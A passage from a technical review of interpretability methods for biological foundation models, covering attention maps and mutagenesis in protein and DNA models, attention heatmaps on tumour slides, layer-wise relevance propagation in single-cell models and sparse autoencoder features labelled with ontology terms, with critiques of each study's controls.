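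They also measured dependence between residues without using attention. They replaced each residue in turn with every possible amino acid, recorded how ESM-2's predictions changed at all other positions, and scored each pair of residues by the strength of the changes. Of the L/2 highest-scoring long-range pairs, 80 per cent were contacts, compared with 67 per cent for a linear coevolution model and 87 per cent for the predictor trained on attention maps. Changing the input revealed much the same contacts as reading the attention weights, which is good evidence that these weights reflect dependencies the model uses. However, it takes much more computation, because a protein of 300 residues needs about 5,700 runs instead of one.

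In another experiment, they hid all but two short segments of a sequence that touch in the folded protein, then gradually revealed the neighbouring residues. This restored the predicted contact about three times as effectively as revealing random residues. The prediction often changed abruptly. In one bacterial protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact with 13 residues visible beside each segment and the complete contact with 14. They conclude that the model has stored statistics about pairs of short sequence patterns, which it can look up without recognising the whole protein.

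### Interventions inside protein models

*Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* (Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, 2025) uses these abrupt changes in contact score to trace how ESM-2 predicts a contact. In the bacterial enzyme MetXA, revealing two more residues raised the score from 0.02 to 0.58, where 1 is the score for the complete sequence. In the yeast enzyme TOP2, revealing four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86.

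Nainani and colleagues broke the model's internal vectors into features with sparse autoencoders. To test a feature, they repeated the successful run but gave the feature its value from the failed run, then measured how far the contact score fell. There were more than ten million combinations of feature and position, so they had to estimate most of these effects from gradients. They then kept the values from the successful run for only the most important combinations and set all others to their values from the failed run. To preserve 70 per cent of the score, 2,401 combinations were enough for MetXA and 1,801 for TOP2.

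The reported figures of 0.022 and 0.015 per cent of all combinations understate the circuits' size, because each autoencoder allows only 64 of its 4,096 features to be active at any position. The share is about 1 per cent of the features that can be active in one run, which is still small.

The important features in an early layer responded to short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further along. Those in later layers responded to particular protein domains, larger units that recur across many proteins. Nainani and colleagues also changed an early feature, recorded the resulting value of a later one, and then set only the later feature to that value in a fresh run. The contact score fell again, which supports the idea that the model uses short patterns to detect domains and domains to predict contacts.

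The labels explain only part of this chain. In one layer, the feature for MetXA's own domain type accounted for 9.5 per cent of the effect Nainani and colleagues were trying to explain, while features for other domains accounted for 38 per cent. They suggest that the model compares related folds, but the labels may also be too narrow. In one layer of TOP2, the part of the vectors that the autoencoder could not reconstruct was almost enough by itself to preserve the contact, so they excluded that layer.

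These experiments show which internal features the predicted contact depends on, which goes well beyond showing that a map agrees with a structure. However, the contact score comes from the predictor built on ESM-2's attention maps, so the results explain how the attention pattern arises but not whether the model needs it to fill in hidden residues. Nainani and colleagues also state that the causal links are internal to the model and are not evidence of biochemical causes.

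In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to predict protein structures and report that the folding depends on a small set of attention heads that track contacts. The Geneformer ablations could not link heads to the model's output, because they measured an attention map instead of the model's predictions. But Lu and colleagues trained their model on known structures, which directly rewards tracking contacts, so the result may not apply to models trained only on sequences.

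### Attention displays in DNA models

DNA has no equivalent of the protein contact map that covers every pair of positions in a sequence, so researchers mostly compare attention with known features, such as gene boundaries or the short patterns that transcription factors bind. *Transformer Architecture and Attention Mechanisms in Genome Data Analysis* (Choi and Lee, 2023) describes attention as helping a model to "focus more on essential or relevant features". That is an assumption about what the weights mean, and researchers have applied it differently in three well-known DNA models.

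After training DNABERT on a task such as recognising promoters, its developers displayed the attention that a special summary token gives to the rest of the sequence. DNABERT's tokens are overlapping k-mers, so a single letter belongs to several tokens, and the display averages their weights. The developers then searched the high-attention stretches for patterns more common in the positive examples than in the negative ones, and compared these patterns with known binding sites. The search uses the class labels, so it can find a pattern that is more common in one class even if DNABERT doesn't rely on it.

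The Nucleotide Transformer is a family of larger models with six-letter tokens. Its developers adapted the method of Vig and colleagues to measure how much of each head's attention went to introns, exons, enhancers and other elements. This can show that a head distinguishes exons from introns, but not which enhancer acts on which gene, because it measures the attention a position receives regardless of where that attention comes from.

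Unlike DNABERT, which is a language model, Enformer learns to predict laboratory measurements, including gene expression and protein binding, from almost 200,000 letters of DNA. Convolutions first compress the sequence into bins of 128 letters, and attention layers then connect the bins. An attention weight between a promoter and a distant enhancer is therefore closer to evidence of regulation than any attention weight in DNABERT. But Enformer computes one set of attention maps for each sequence and uses it to predict the measurements for every cell type. An enhancer that is active in liver and silent in neurons gets the same attention weights in both, so the maps can't explain why its activity differs.

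Many newer DNA models use little or no attention. HyenaDNA and Caduceus have no attention layers. Evo 2 has a few but relies mostly on convolutions, so its attention maps leave out most of its computation. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have instead examined Evo 2's sparse features, some of which correlate with exons, introns and binding patterns.

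### In silico mutagenesis and dependency maps

In silico mutagenesis works with any of these models, because it needs only the input and the output. Suppose a model predicts an expression level of 8 for a gene, and a nearby enhancer contains the sequence AGATAA. The core of this sequence, GATA, is the pattern to which the transcription factor GATA1 binds. The analysis proceeds as follows:

1. Run the unchanged sequence and record the prediction of 8.
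2. Change the first letter to C, G and T in turn, and record the three new predictions.
3. Restore that letter and do the same for the other five, which makes 18 altered sequences in total.
4. Average the three predictions for each letter and subtract the result from 8.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Original letter | Average prediction after a change | Drop |
|---|---|---|
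| A | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| G | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| A | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| T | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| A | 7.2 | 0.8 |

The drops show how much the prediction depends on the letters GATA. An attention map of the same sequence would not show the size or direction of the effect, and in Enformer all six letters would usually fall into the same bin.

Testing one change at a time can miss redundant elements. If the enhancer contains two GATA sites and either is enough for an output of 8, damaging only one has no effect, so the table would contain only zeros. Damaging both might lower the output to 2. Testing all pairs of changes takes a lot of computation, and even testing single changes across Enformer's full input would require almost 600,000 runs.

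Nucleotide dependency maps show which positions depend on one another in a DNA language model. As in the substitution test that Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues applied to ESM-2, the method changes one letter and records how the predicted probabilities shift at every other position. Suppose a stretch of DNA encodes an RNA molecule in which a G at position 5 pairs with a C at position 20. The model gives C at position 20 a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. When the G is changed to an A, the probability falls to 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds have changed by a factor of 16, so the dependency is log₂ 16 = 4. The map records the largest such shift for each pair of positions. It needs only three runs per position, one for each alternative letter, because each run covers all the other positions.

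Both methods alter the model's input, so they identify what causes its output to change. Single-letter variants are common in nature, which makes these changes more realistic than deleting a gene from Geneformer's ranked list. In DNABERT-2, however, changing one letter can shift the boundaries between tokens, which may account for part of the effect. Only an editing experiment can show whether the change has the same effect in a cell.

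### Central Dogma Transformer II

Ota (2026) makes a much stronger claim for attention in *Central Dogma Transformer II*, published in September, describing the model (CDT-II) as an "AI microscope" whose attention maps recover known regulatory elements and gene networks. CDT-II receives the expression of 2,361 genes in one cell and Enformer's vectors for 896 bins of DNA around the site that experimenters targeted. One attention layer weights the DNA bins for each gene, which produces a map of genes against genomic positions. The model predicts the change in each gene's expression relative to the average control cell.

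The data come from a CRISPRi experiment in K562 cells. Ota withheld all cells in which CRISPRi targeted any of five genes, including the transcription factor GFI1B. For these unseen perturbations, the predicted and measured average changes had a mean correlation of 0.84. Ota takes this accuracy as evidence that the model has learned the underlying regulation.

The prediction task is much easier than it sounds, though. For each gene, the correct answer is log₂((x + 1)/(m + 1)), where x is its expression in the perturbed cell and m is its average in control cells. The model receives x as input, and m is the same for every cell. If a gene has an average of 7 in control cells and a value of 15 in this cell, the answer is log₂(16/8) = 1. A model could get this right by learning one constant per gene, without using the DNA input or identifying which gene was targeted. Withholding perturbations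 doesn't prevent this. Testing a version without the DNA vectors would show how much they contribute, but Ota's only ablation compares different sets of genes.

The best-known result concerns CTCF, a protein that helps to organise DNA into loops. ENCODE, a public catalogue of regulatory elements, lists where CTCF binds in K562 cells. Ota found that the 10 per cent of bins with the highest attention contained 7.67 times as many of these sites as expected, averaged over 28 target genes. The maximum is 10, which a gene reaches if all its CTCF sites are in the selected bins. Only five of the 28 genes were withheld from training.

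Distance from the gene's start site is an obvious confounder. The DNA window for each of the 28 target genes is centred on that site, and CTCF often binds near the start of genes, so a map that was simply highest near the centre would score well. Ota compared the result with randomly selected bins and, in a separate analysis of the five withheld genes, with attention profiles shifted along the window. Neither control keeps the attention near the centre, so neither rules out this explanation. The lack of a distance-matched control is serious because matching for distance removed nearly all the predictive value of ChromFound's vectors for enhancer–promoter pairs.

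The enrichment may also come from Enformer, which was trained partly on maps of protein binding, so its vectors already contain information about regulatory elements. Ota acknowledges this but argues that CDT-II's own layers transform the vectors substantially. Giving the same vectors to an untrained copy of CDT-II would show how much of the enrichment comes from CDT-II's training. The map also covers only the DNA around the targeted site, while most of the 2,361 genes are elsewhere in the genome. For those genes, a high weight on a CTCF site can't indicate a nearby element that controls them.

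For the gene network, Ota ranked all genes by the attention from GFI1B to each of them and compared the top 100 with the 100 genes that changed most when GFI1B was turned down. The lists shared 28 genes, 6.6 times the 4.2 expected by chance. As in Kendiukhov's tests, this could happen if attention is generally higher for genes that change easily after any perturbation. Ota doesn't report a control for this. A simple one would be to rank the genes by attention from other genes instead, and check whether the overlap with the genes that changed is just as large.

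Ota also calculated how strongly the model's predictions respond to small changes in each input gene. These gradients had an average correlation of 0.82 with the measured effects of the five withheld perturbations. But Ota defines a gene's measured effect as its average absolute change across perturbed cells, which is large for any variable gene. Suppose a perturbation doesn't affect a gene, whose level is 0 in half the cells and 6 in the other half. The control average is then 3. If 1 is added to each level before taking log2 ratios, the changes from that average are −2 and about +0.8, giving a measured effect of about 1.4.

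When Ota set a gene's expression to zero in CDT-II and recorded the predicted changes, their correlation with the experimental results was only about 0.07. Ota attributes this to the extreme input, which is far from the training data. That may be part of the reason, but zeros are common in single-cell data. Of the analyses of CDT-II, this direct intervention most closely matches the laboratory experiment, yet it agrees least with the experimental results.

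### Attention on tumour slides

Pathology models work with images of stained tissue. A slide is too large to process at once, so researchers cut it into thousands of patches, and a foundation model turns each patch into a vector. A separate attention layer then gives each patch a weight and uses the weights to average the vectors into one for the whole slide. The heatmap shows these weights, not attention inside the foundation model.

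In *Do Foundation Models See Biology?*, Srikanthan, Jamzad and colleagues (2026) tested such heatmaps in glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They compared five pathology foundation models and ResNet50, an older network trained on everyday photographs. Using slides from 171 patients, they trained attention layers to predict genetic alterations, such as extra copies of the gene EGFR. They then applied the layers to 18 other tumour samples in which spatial transcriptomics had measured gene expression at thousands of known spots on the tissue. These measurements provided evidence of the biology at each spot that did not depend on the image.

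For each sample, Srikanthan and colleagues compared the 10 per cent of spots with the highest attention to the 10 per cent with the lowest, using 87 signatures that ranged from single genes to large pathways. They measured the differences with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.329 for pathways, 0.194 for glioblastoma expression programmes and 0.055 for individual genes. They conclude that attention tracks the combined activity of many genes more than individual molecular events.

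Averaging alone could produce much of this difference. Measurements of a single gene at one spot are noisy, and combining many genes cancels some of the noise. If 36 genes each have a d of 0.055 and their noise is independent, their average has a d of 0.055 × √36 = 0.33, the same as the figure for pathways. Genes in a pathway are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A fair test would still compare each pathway with random gene sets of the same size.

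This problem affects the comparison between models less, because all of them are evaluated against the same signatures. Srikanthan and colleagues measured the smoothness of each heatmap with Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring spots have similar values.

| Model | Smoothness (Moran's I) | Enrichment for pathways (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.595 | 0.161 |
| Average of the five foundation models | 0.464 | 0.363 |
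| CONCH v1.5, the least smooth | 0.363 | 0.403 |

ResNet50 produced the smoothest maps, but they matched the measured biology least. Pathologists usually judge heatmaps by eye and could easily mistake the large connected regions in these maps for meaningful anatomy. The foundation models also differed from one another. GigaPath gave more attention to regions rich in neuronal genes (d = 0.355), while H-Optimus-1 gave them less (d = −0.200).

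A match with gene expression doesn't show that the highlighted tissue determined the prediction. This classifier adds up the patches' contributions, so one could calculate each patch's share of the prediction exactly. Each contribution is the attention weight multiplied by a score for the patch's content, so a patch that stands out on the heatmap may add almost nothing, like gene A in the first toy example. Srikanthan and colleagues compared only the weights with gene expression.

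The high-attention spots were enriched for genes typical of tumour cells, which Srikanthan and colleagues consider consistent with the alterations arising in the tumour. But a layer that had only learned to tell tumour from normal tissue would show the same pattern, whatever alteration it was meant to predict. For extra copies of the gene PDGFRA, the layers trained on that task alone reached an AUROC of at most 0.548 in internal tests, little better than guessing. Srikanthan and colleagues acknowledge that the associations could reflect either a causal link to the alterations or shared features of the tissue's appearance.

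## Relevance scores checked against a simulated gene network

Calculating how much one input contributed to a prediction is harder in a transformer than in a slide classifier with a single attention layer, because the calculation has to go back through many attention layers and the feed-forward networks between them. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did this for scGPT and Cell2Sentence using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They also applied LRP to simulated cells whose gene network they knew completely, which avoids the problem of links missing from databases such as TRRUST.

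### Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for image classifiers. Applied to a cell, it has four steps:

1. Choose one output, such as the score for "T cell", run the cell through the network and store the value of every unit.
2. Treat the output score as the total relevance to be shared out.
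3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. A unit with value a_i and connection weight w_ik to unit k receives R_k · a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk, where R_k is the relevance of k and the sum covers all of k's inputs.
4. Repeat this down to the input and add up what each gene receives.

Suppose two genes, P and Q, feed into two hidden units, u and v. P contributes 3 to u and Q contributes 1, so u has a value of 4. P contributes 2 to v and Q contributes −1, so v has a value of 1. The output is u + 2v = 6, of which u accounts for 4 and v for 2. Each unit's share is then divided between the genes in proportion to their contributions. P receives 3 from u and 2 × 2/1 = 4 from v, while Q receives 1 from u and −2 from v. The relevances are therefore 7 for P and −1 for Q, which add up to the output of 6.

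Deleting Q would indeed raise the output by 1. Deleting P would lower it by 7 in a linear network, but by only 5 if the hidden units can't fall below zero, as in many networks. Relevance scores therefore estimate the effect of a deletion and can be wrong.

A cell's attention map is the same whichever output is being explained, whether a high score for "T cell" or a low score for "B cell". Relevance is calculated starting from the chosen score, can be positive or negative, and accounts for the value vectors and feed-forward networks as well as attention.

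Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints that several rules satisfy, and these rules treat attention differently. In the toy example with attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 0, 5 and −2, the CP-LRP rule holds the weights constant and gives genes A, B and C relevances of 0, 1.0 and −0.2. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance back through the weights to the queries and keys, so A can receive some relevance even though its value is zero.

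*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that AttnLRP's equal split makes relevance depend on the order of multiplication. If a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 by multiplying 2 and 3 first, the three inputs get relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In either order, setting any one input to zero changes the output by 24. For the language model BERT on short film reviews, the correlation between a word's relevance and the effect of removing that word alone was 0.52 under CP-LRP and 0.22 under AttnLRP. On longer reviews, both correlations were about 0.25.

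Rezaei Jafari and colleagues therefore checked LRP on their own models before using it. They perturbed a cell's genes from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and recorded the score for the predicted cell type throughout. The table shows the gap between the two resulting curves, which is large if the ranking puts the genes that most affect the model's prediction first. The scale differs between models, so only values within a column can be compared.

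| Ranking | Cell2Sentence (Pythia-410M) | Cell2Sentence (Gemma2-2B) | scGPT (blood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with the CP-LRP rule | 1.20 | 1.09 | 4.95 |
| LRP with the AttnLRP rule | 1.28 | 0.95 | 5.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.16 | 0.07 | −1.58 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. It did no better than a random order in both Cell2Sentence models, and better in scGPT but still far worse than LRP. Integrated gradients, which can assign relevance to an input channel that carries no information, did well in only one of the three models. These results are direct evidence that LRP finds causes in these models that attention misses, although perturbing many genes produces cells unlike any in the training data.

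### Marker genes in cell typing

Cell2Sentence turns a cell into text by listing the names of its genes from highest to lowest expression, and gives the list to a language model, here Pythia or Gemma 2. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze these models and scGPT and trained linear probes on about 61,000 blood cells of four types and 22 subtypes, and about 61,000 nuclei from seven types of brain cell. They then traced the probe's score for the predicted type back to the genes. The resulting gene scores depend on both the model and the probe, so they don't show whether Cell2Sentence relies on the same genes when it generates text.

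The relevance ranking was compared with known markers using average precision. Each time the ranked list reaches a marker, this measure takes the share of markers among the genes listed so far, and it then averages these shares. If a cell has two markers, at ranks 1 and 4, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4 and the average precision is 0.75. A random ranking scores roughly the proportion of all genes that are markers.

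Relevance recovered markers far better than expression level did in every model and both tissues. But expression level is a weak baseline, because the most highly expressed genes in almost any cell are housekeeping genes. The marker panels also came partly from the benchmark data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues collected candidates from databases and atlases, then assessed them by how specifically each cell type expressed them in those same data. A probe trained to separate the cell types would be expected to rely on such genes. Ranking each gene by its expression relative to its average across cells would have been a harder baseline to beat, and it needs no foundation model.

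For blood subtypes, average precision was lower when the prediction was wrong. On the broader types, no model made more than five errors, too few to compare. Since the comparison uses the markers of the predicted type, a misclassified cell may score low simply because it expresses few of them. A low score could still be a useful warning, because computing it doesn't require the true label.

### Position and expression in Cell2Sentence

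Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also divided lists of 200 genes into ten equal parts and added up the relevance in each. Relevance was highest in the first part and declined steadily, most steeply in Gemma.

The decline may occur because highly expressed genes carry more information about the cell, or because the model gives more weight to early positions, whichever genes occupy them. The second explanation is plausible because in this architecture each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so earlier genes can influence more positions than later ones.

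Cell2Sentence lists genes in order of expression, so existing cells can't show whether relevance scores decline because of a gene's position in the list or its expression level. Shuffling the list would break the link between position and the real expression levels, but position is the only information Cell2Sentence receives about expression, so a shuffled list would represent a different cell. scGPT is a useful comparison because it receives expression as a separate value, so a decline with expression rank in scGPT can't come from the order of a list.

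Standard LRP rules also assign relevance to tokens but none to position, as Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting LRP*. They propose treating each input as a token paired with a position. Their rules cover the rotary encoding in Pythia and Gemma, which rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Applying their rules would show how much of the relevance passes through position. In Cell2Sentence, a large share could mean either that the model takes a shortcut or that it correctly infers expression from position.

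The steeper decline in Gemma may also be partly due to the method, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the CP-LRP rule for Gemma and AttnLRP for Pythia, choosing for each model the rule that did better in the perturbation test.

### Shared markers in context

Closely related cell types often share markers. For example, CCL5 and GZMA mark both CD4 and CD8 effector memory T cells. To find out whether such genes matter alone or only in combination with others, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the method from *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which assigns relevance to logical combinations of inputs. It splits a prediction into terms for single genes, pairs and larger groups.

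In a hypothetical example, CCL5 alone contributes 0.1 to the difference between the CD8 and CD4 scores, CCL5 and GZMA together contribute another 0.1, and CCL5 together with a third gene that is not a shared marker contributes another 0.8. The relevance of the shared markers in full context is 1.0, the sum of all terms that include at least one of them. Their relevance without context is 0.2, the sum of the terms made up entirely of shared markers.

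In four pairs of T cell subtypes, relevance without context stayed near zero in both scGPT and Cell2Sentence, while relevance in full context varied much more and often favoured one subtype. In Cell2Sentence, for instance, the relevance of CCL5 and GZMA favoured CD8 cells, whose gene lists also included these two genes far more often. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that shared markers become informative mainly through interactions with other genes.

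That may be true, but a near-zero result alone is weak evidence for it. The Cell2Sentence model received 1,000 genes per cell and mixed them in 26 layers, so terms confined to two genes may be tiny for any pair. Running the same analysis on markers that distinguish the subtypes, such as CD8A for CD4 against CD8 cells, would show whether the near-zero result is specific to shared markers.

### The simulated network

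For the second half of the study, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated cells with 128 genes. Each gene has ten randomly chosen regulators, which raise or lower its expression with varying strength. A matrix A represents all the links, and a perturbation γ raises or lowers the expression of one gene. The direct effects are Aγ, and the total effects, after the network reaches a new steady state, are −A⁻¹γ.

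In a chain of three genes, X raises W with a strength of 2, W lowers Z with a strength of 1, and every gene decays at a rate of 1. Raising X by 1 therefore raises W by 2 and lowers Z by 2. W and Z change by the same amount, but X affects W directly and Z only through W.

The model combined scGPT, trained from scratch on 8 million unperturbed cells, with STATE, a network that predicts how a population of cells responds to a perturbation. Both were then trained together on about a million perturbed cells. Each of the 128 genes was perturbed in two contexts, and half of the network's links were rewired in the second. The combined model was only moderately accurate. Its predicted profile was closer to the correct perturbation than to 96 per cent of the others, but its average error over all genes was 0.855, higher than the 0.606 from predicting the same average profile every time. On the 20 genes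 that changed most, its error was lower than the average profile's (1.123 against 1.256).

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two kinds of relevance with the true network. Perturbation relevance measures how much the input that identifies the perturbed gene contributes to each predicted expression level. Same-cell gene relevance measures how much the perturbed gene's expression in the control cell contributes.

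| Score | Finds direct links | Gets their signs right | Tracks total effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured expression changes | Best | Best | Best |
| Predicted expression changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perturbation relevance | About as well as predicted changes | About as well as predicted changes | Slightly better than predicted changes |
| Same-cell gene relevance | Modestly (p = 0.001) | No | No |

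Perturbation relevance thus adds little to subtracting the control profile from the model's prediction. Removing the perturbation input gave nearly the same results, which supports the view that the relevance scores describe the model accurately. But the test cells came from the same 128 perturbations as the training cells, so the model could have learned the response to each perturbation without learning which genes regulate which. The measured changes, which anyone with such data could use directly, also matched the network much better than any score from the model.

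Same-cell gene relevance is a more interesting test because it can show whether the model connects a regulator's expression to that of its targets. The relevance scores identified more direct links than expected by chance, but didn't show whether a regulator raises or lowers its target. One possible reason is that relevance divides up a gene's predicted level rather than the change in that level.

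Masking the perturbed gene in the control cell, which intervenes directly on the same input, identified hardly more direct links than would be expected by chance. The model may be able to infer a masked gene's level from the other genes, in which case masking would understate the gene's role.

### What randomised networks rule out

The p-value of 0.001 comes from comparing the true network with 999 rewired versions of it. To rewire the network, one repeatedly picks two links, say from a to b and from c to d, and swaps their targets, so that a regulates d and c regulates b. Each gene keeps the same number of regulators and targets. None of the 999 rewired networks matched the scores as well as the true one, which gives the smallest p-value possible with that many networks.

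The control matters because the number of links can predict a lot on its own. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, approximate the chance that two genes are linked in a rewired network as

P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²)

where u is the regulator's number of targets, v is the target's number of regulators and m is the total number of links. In a network of 1,000 links, a regulator with 50 targets and a gene with 20 regulators have a 73 per cent chance of being linked. For a regulator with 5 targets and a gene with 2 regulators, the chance is 1 per cent. Zietz and colleagues found that such scores reconstruct hidden parts of a biological network very well. They fail when the test network comes from systematic experiments and the link counts from published literature, where well-studied genes have more recorded links.

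A score that beats the rewired networks must therefore contain information about particular pairs, but it may not distinguish direct from indirect targets. Most of the 127 candidates for each perturbation are not direct targets, so a score that only tracks the size of the response could beat the rewired networks if direct targets tend to respond more. The simulation was also easier than real biology in one respect, because every gene had ten regulators and there were no heavily regulated hub genes that could boost a score's performance.

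Rezaei Jafari and colleagues then simulated a biologist who knows only part of the network. For each perturbation, they took the six genes that changed most and treated only the direct targets among them as known. They counted how many of these known targets appeared among a score's top 20 genes. All the scores did better than with randomly chosen targets or swapped perturbations, but none did significantly better than with the rewired networks.

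The first two controls are easy to beat because a score only has to rank strongly responding genes highly. Rewiring keeps the same six candidate genes but changes which of them count as direct targets, so a score that puts all six in its top 20 does equally well on the true and rewired networks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores didn't distinguish direct targets from other responding genes. But the top-20 cut-off may be too loose to show that, because a score that ranked the direct targets 1 to 3 and the other three genes 4 to 6 would also get perfect results on both networks. Comparing ranks within the six would be a more sensitive test.

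### Relevance as a check on predictions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found relevance more useful for judging the model's reliability than for learning about the network. For each perturbation, they calculated the share of total relevance assigned to the perturbation input rather than to the control cells and other inputs. This share had a rank correlation of 0.897 with prediction accuracy, or 0.666 after they adjusted for the size and spread of the predicted changes. A low share could therefore help identify doubtful predictions before anyone does an experiment, at least for perturbations like those in the training data.

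After five rounds of training, perturbation relevance already recovered more known targets than it did in untrained models, but the predicted expression changes did not. Only the STATE part had been trained by then, because scGPT's parameters were still frozen.

In a May 2026 *Nature Biotechnology* article, Gold and colleagues apply attribution to real cells on a much larger scale. They score how much each gene influences a model's representation of a cell, rather than a particular prediction. The accompanying software, Genentech's *SIGnature*, contains precomputed scores for dozens of cell types from hundreds of studies, so biologists can search for cells in which a given set of genes scores highly. According to Genentech's *SIGnature Model Files* (2025), the software works with four kinds of model, including scFoundation and scVI.

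Such a search can find cells that a model represents similarly, even across studies that no one thought to compare, but it can't show that the genes control those cells' state. CD8A, for example, can be highly relevant to a prediction of "CD8 T cell" simply because those cells express it. Testing whether a gene matters to the cell requires an experiment, such as the knockout of TEAD4 in heart muscle cells.

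## Sparse features labelled with ontology terms

Attribution methods such as LRP divide a prediction among the input genes. Sparse autoencoders instead break the model's internal vectors into features that researchers can name, switch off or amplify. Several groups have trained them on single-cell models and named the features after Gene Ontology terms or known pathways. The names come from overlap with gene lists, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether a feature plays the role it is named for, in the model or in the cell.

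### How the autoencoder splits a vector

A network can represent more concepts than its vectors have coordinates if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at a time. Researchers call this superposition. Each coordinate then contributes to many concepts, so inspecting coordinates one by one gives a jumble. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover the separate directions. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used the following version on Geneformer and scGPT, whose own parameters stayed frozen:

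1. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector x, subtracts the average vector μ and computes h = W_enc(x − μ) + b_enc, which has one entry per feature.
2. A rule called TopK keeps the 32 largest entries and sets all others to zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = W_dec·h_sparse + μ. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖².

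Some autoencoders have no fixed limit on the number of active features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) keeps every positive entry and penalizes their sum in the loss.

Suppose a model's vectors have two coordinates but represent three concepts, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, and TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest result. For x = (3, 4), the dot products are 3, 4 and 5, so TopK keeps the 5 and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which equals x. The autoencoder also reconstructs (3, 0) and (0, 4) exactly from one feature each, so it separates three concepts that share two coordinates.

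However, (3, 4) could also have come from the first two concepts both being present, with strengths of 3 and 4. The autoencoder would still pick the third feature, because the constraint favours descriptions with fewer features. The autoencoder separates mixed signals correctly only if the real signals are sparse too.

### From top genes to a label

The autoencoder's features are numbered and have no names. Kendiukhov labeled each one as follows:

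1. Run many cells through the model and record the feature's value at every gene's position.
2. Average the values for each gene and take the 20 genes with the highest averages.
3. Count how many of the 20 belong to each gene set in the Gene Ontology, two pathway databases (KEGG and Reactome), STRING and TRRUST.
4. Use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely an overlap of that size would be by chance, correct for the number of tests, and keep the gene sets that pass.

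If a pathway contains 100 of 10,000 genes, 20 random genes would include 0.2 of its members on average. They would include five only about once in a million draws, so a feature with five of the pathway's members among its top 20 genes would get the pathway's name. In Geneformer's first layer, for example, one feature has MKI67, CENPF, TOP2A, CDK1 and AURKB among its top genes and is labeled as mitosis.

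That label is reasonable, but it describes where the feature is active, and the procedure doesn't test what later layers do with it. Genes for cell division rise together in dividing cells, so a feature that tracks their co-expression would get the same label as one that represents a mechanism of division. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of sparse autoencoders, makes the general point that establishing what a feature does in the model takes an intervention, "not another measurement of the same representation".

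Labels can also seem wrong for the cells studied. Kendiukhov trained the Geneformer autoencoders on K562 cells, which are not B cells, yet one feature is labeled "B cell activation". Another is labeled "Herpes simplex infection", although the cells had not been infected. Both labels can be statistically correct because pathways share many genes. The labeled Geneformer features have almost eight significant terms each on average, so the displayed name is chosen from several.

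### The Geneformer and scGPT atlases

Kendiukhov trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of both models and published the features as two online atlases.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Cells used for training | 2,000 K562 cells | 3,000 immune, kidney and lung cells |
| Coordinates per vector | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Active features in all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
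| Variation reconstructed, by layer | 76.8–85.3% | 85.7–93.5% |
| Features with at least one label | 43,241 (52%) | 7,595 (31%) |

Kendiukhov set the number of features at four times the number of coordinates, and a concept that persists through 18 layers can be counted 18 times, so the total of about 107,000 features is not a count of the concepts the models have learned. He also reports that singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, misses 99.8 per cent of Geneformer's features, but he compared the 4,608 features in each layer with only 50 such directions. Since the features are nearly perpendicular to one another, about 99 per cent would have failed to match even if every direction had matched one feature.

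To test whether Geneformer's features reflect gene regulation, Kendiukhov used cells in which CRISPRi had reduced the expression of one of 100 genes, including 48 transcription factors with targets in TRRUST. He ran 20 cells per gene through the model and compared the features at layer 11 with those in control cells. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But only three of the 48 transcription factors had known targets that overlapped significantly with the top genes of the changed features.

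When he retrained the autoencoder on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from other tissues, the number of matching factors rose from three to five, but none of the original three matched again. If each factor had a 5 per cent chance of a false match, two or three of the 48 would match by luck, so neither result is clear evidence of regulatory knowledge.

The test is too weak to establish Kendiukhov's conclusion that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the autoencoder. On average, only 2.5 features changed per perturbation, each represented by 20 genes, and TRRUST is incomplete. A useful comparison would be how often the genes whose measured expression changed in the same 20 cells match TRRUST. If they rarely do, the low number is not specific to Geneformer.

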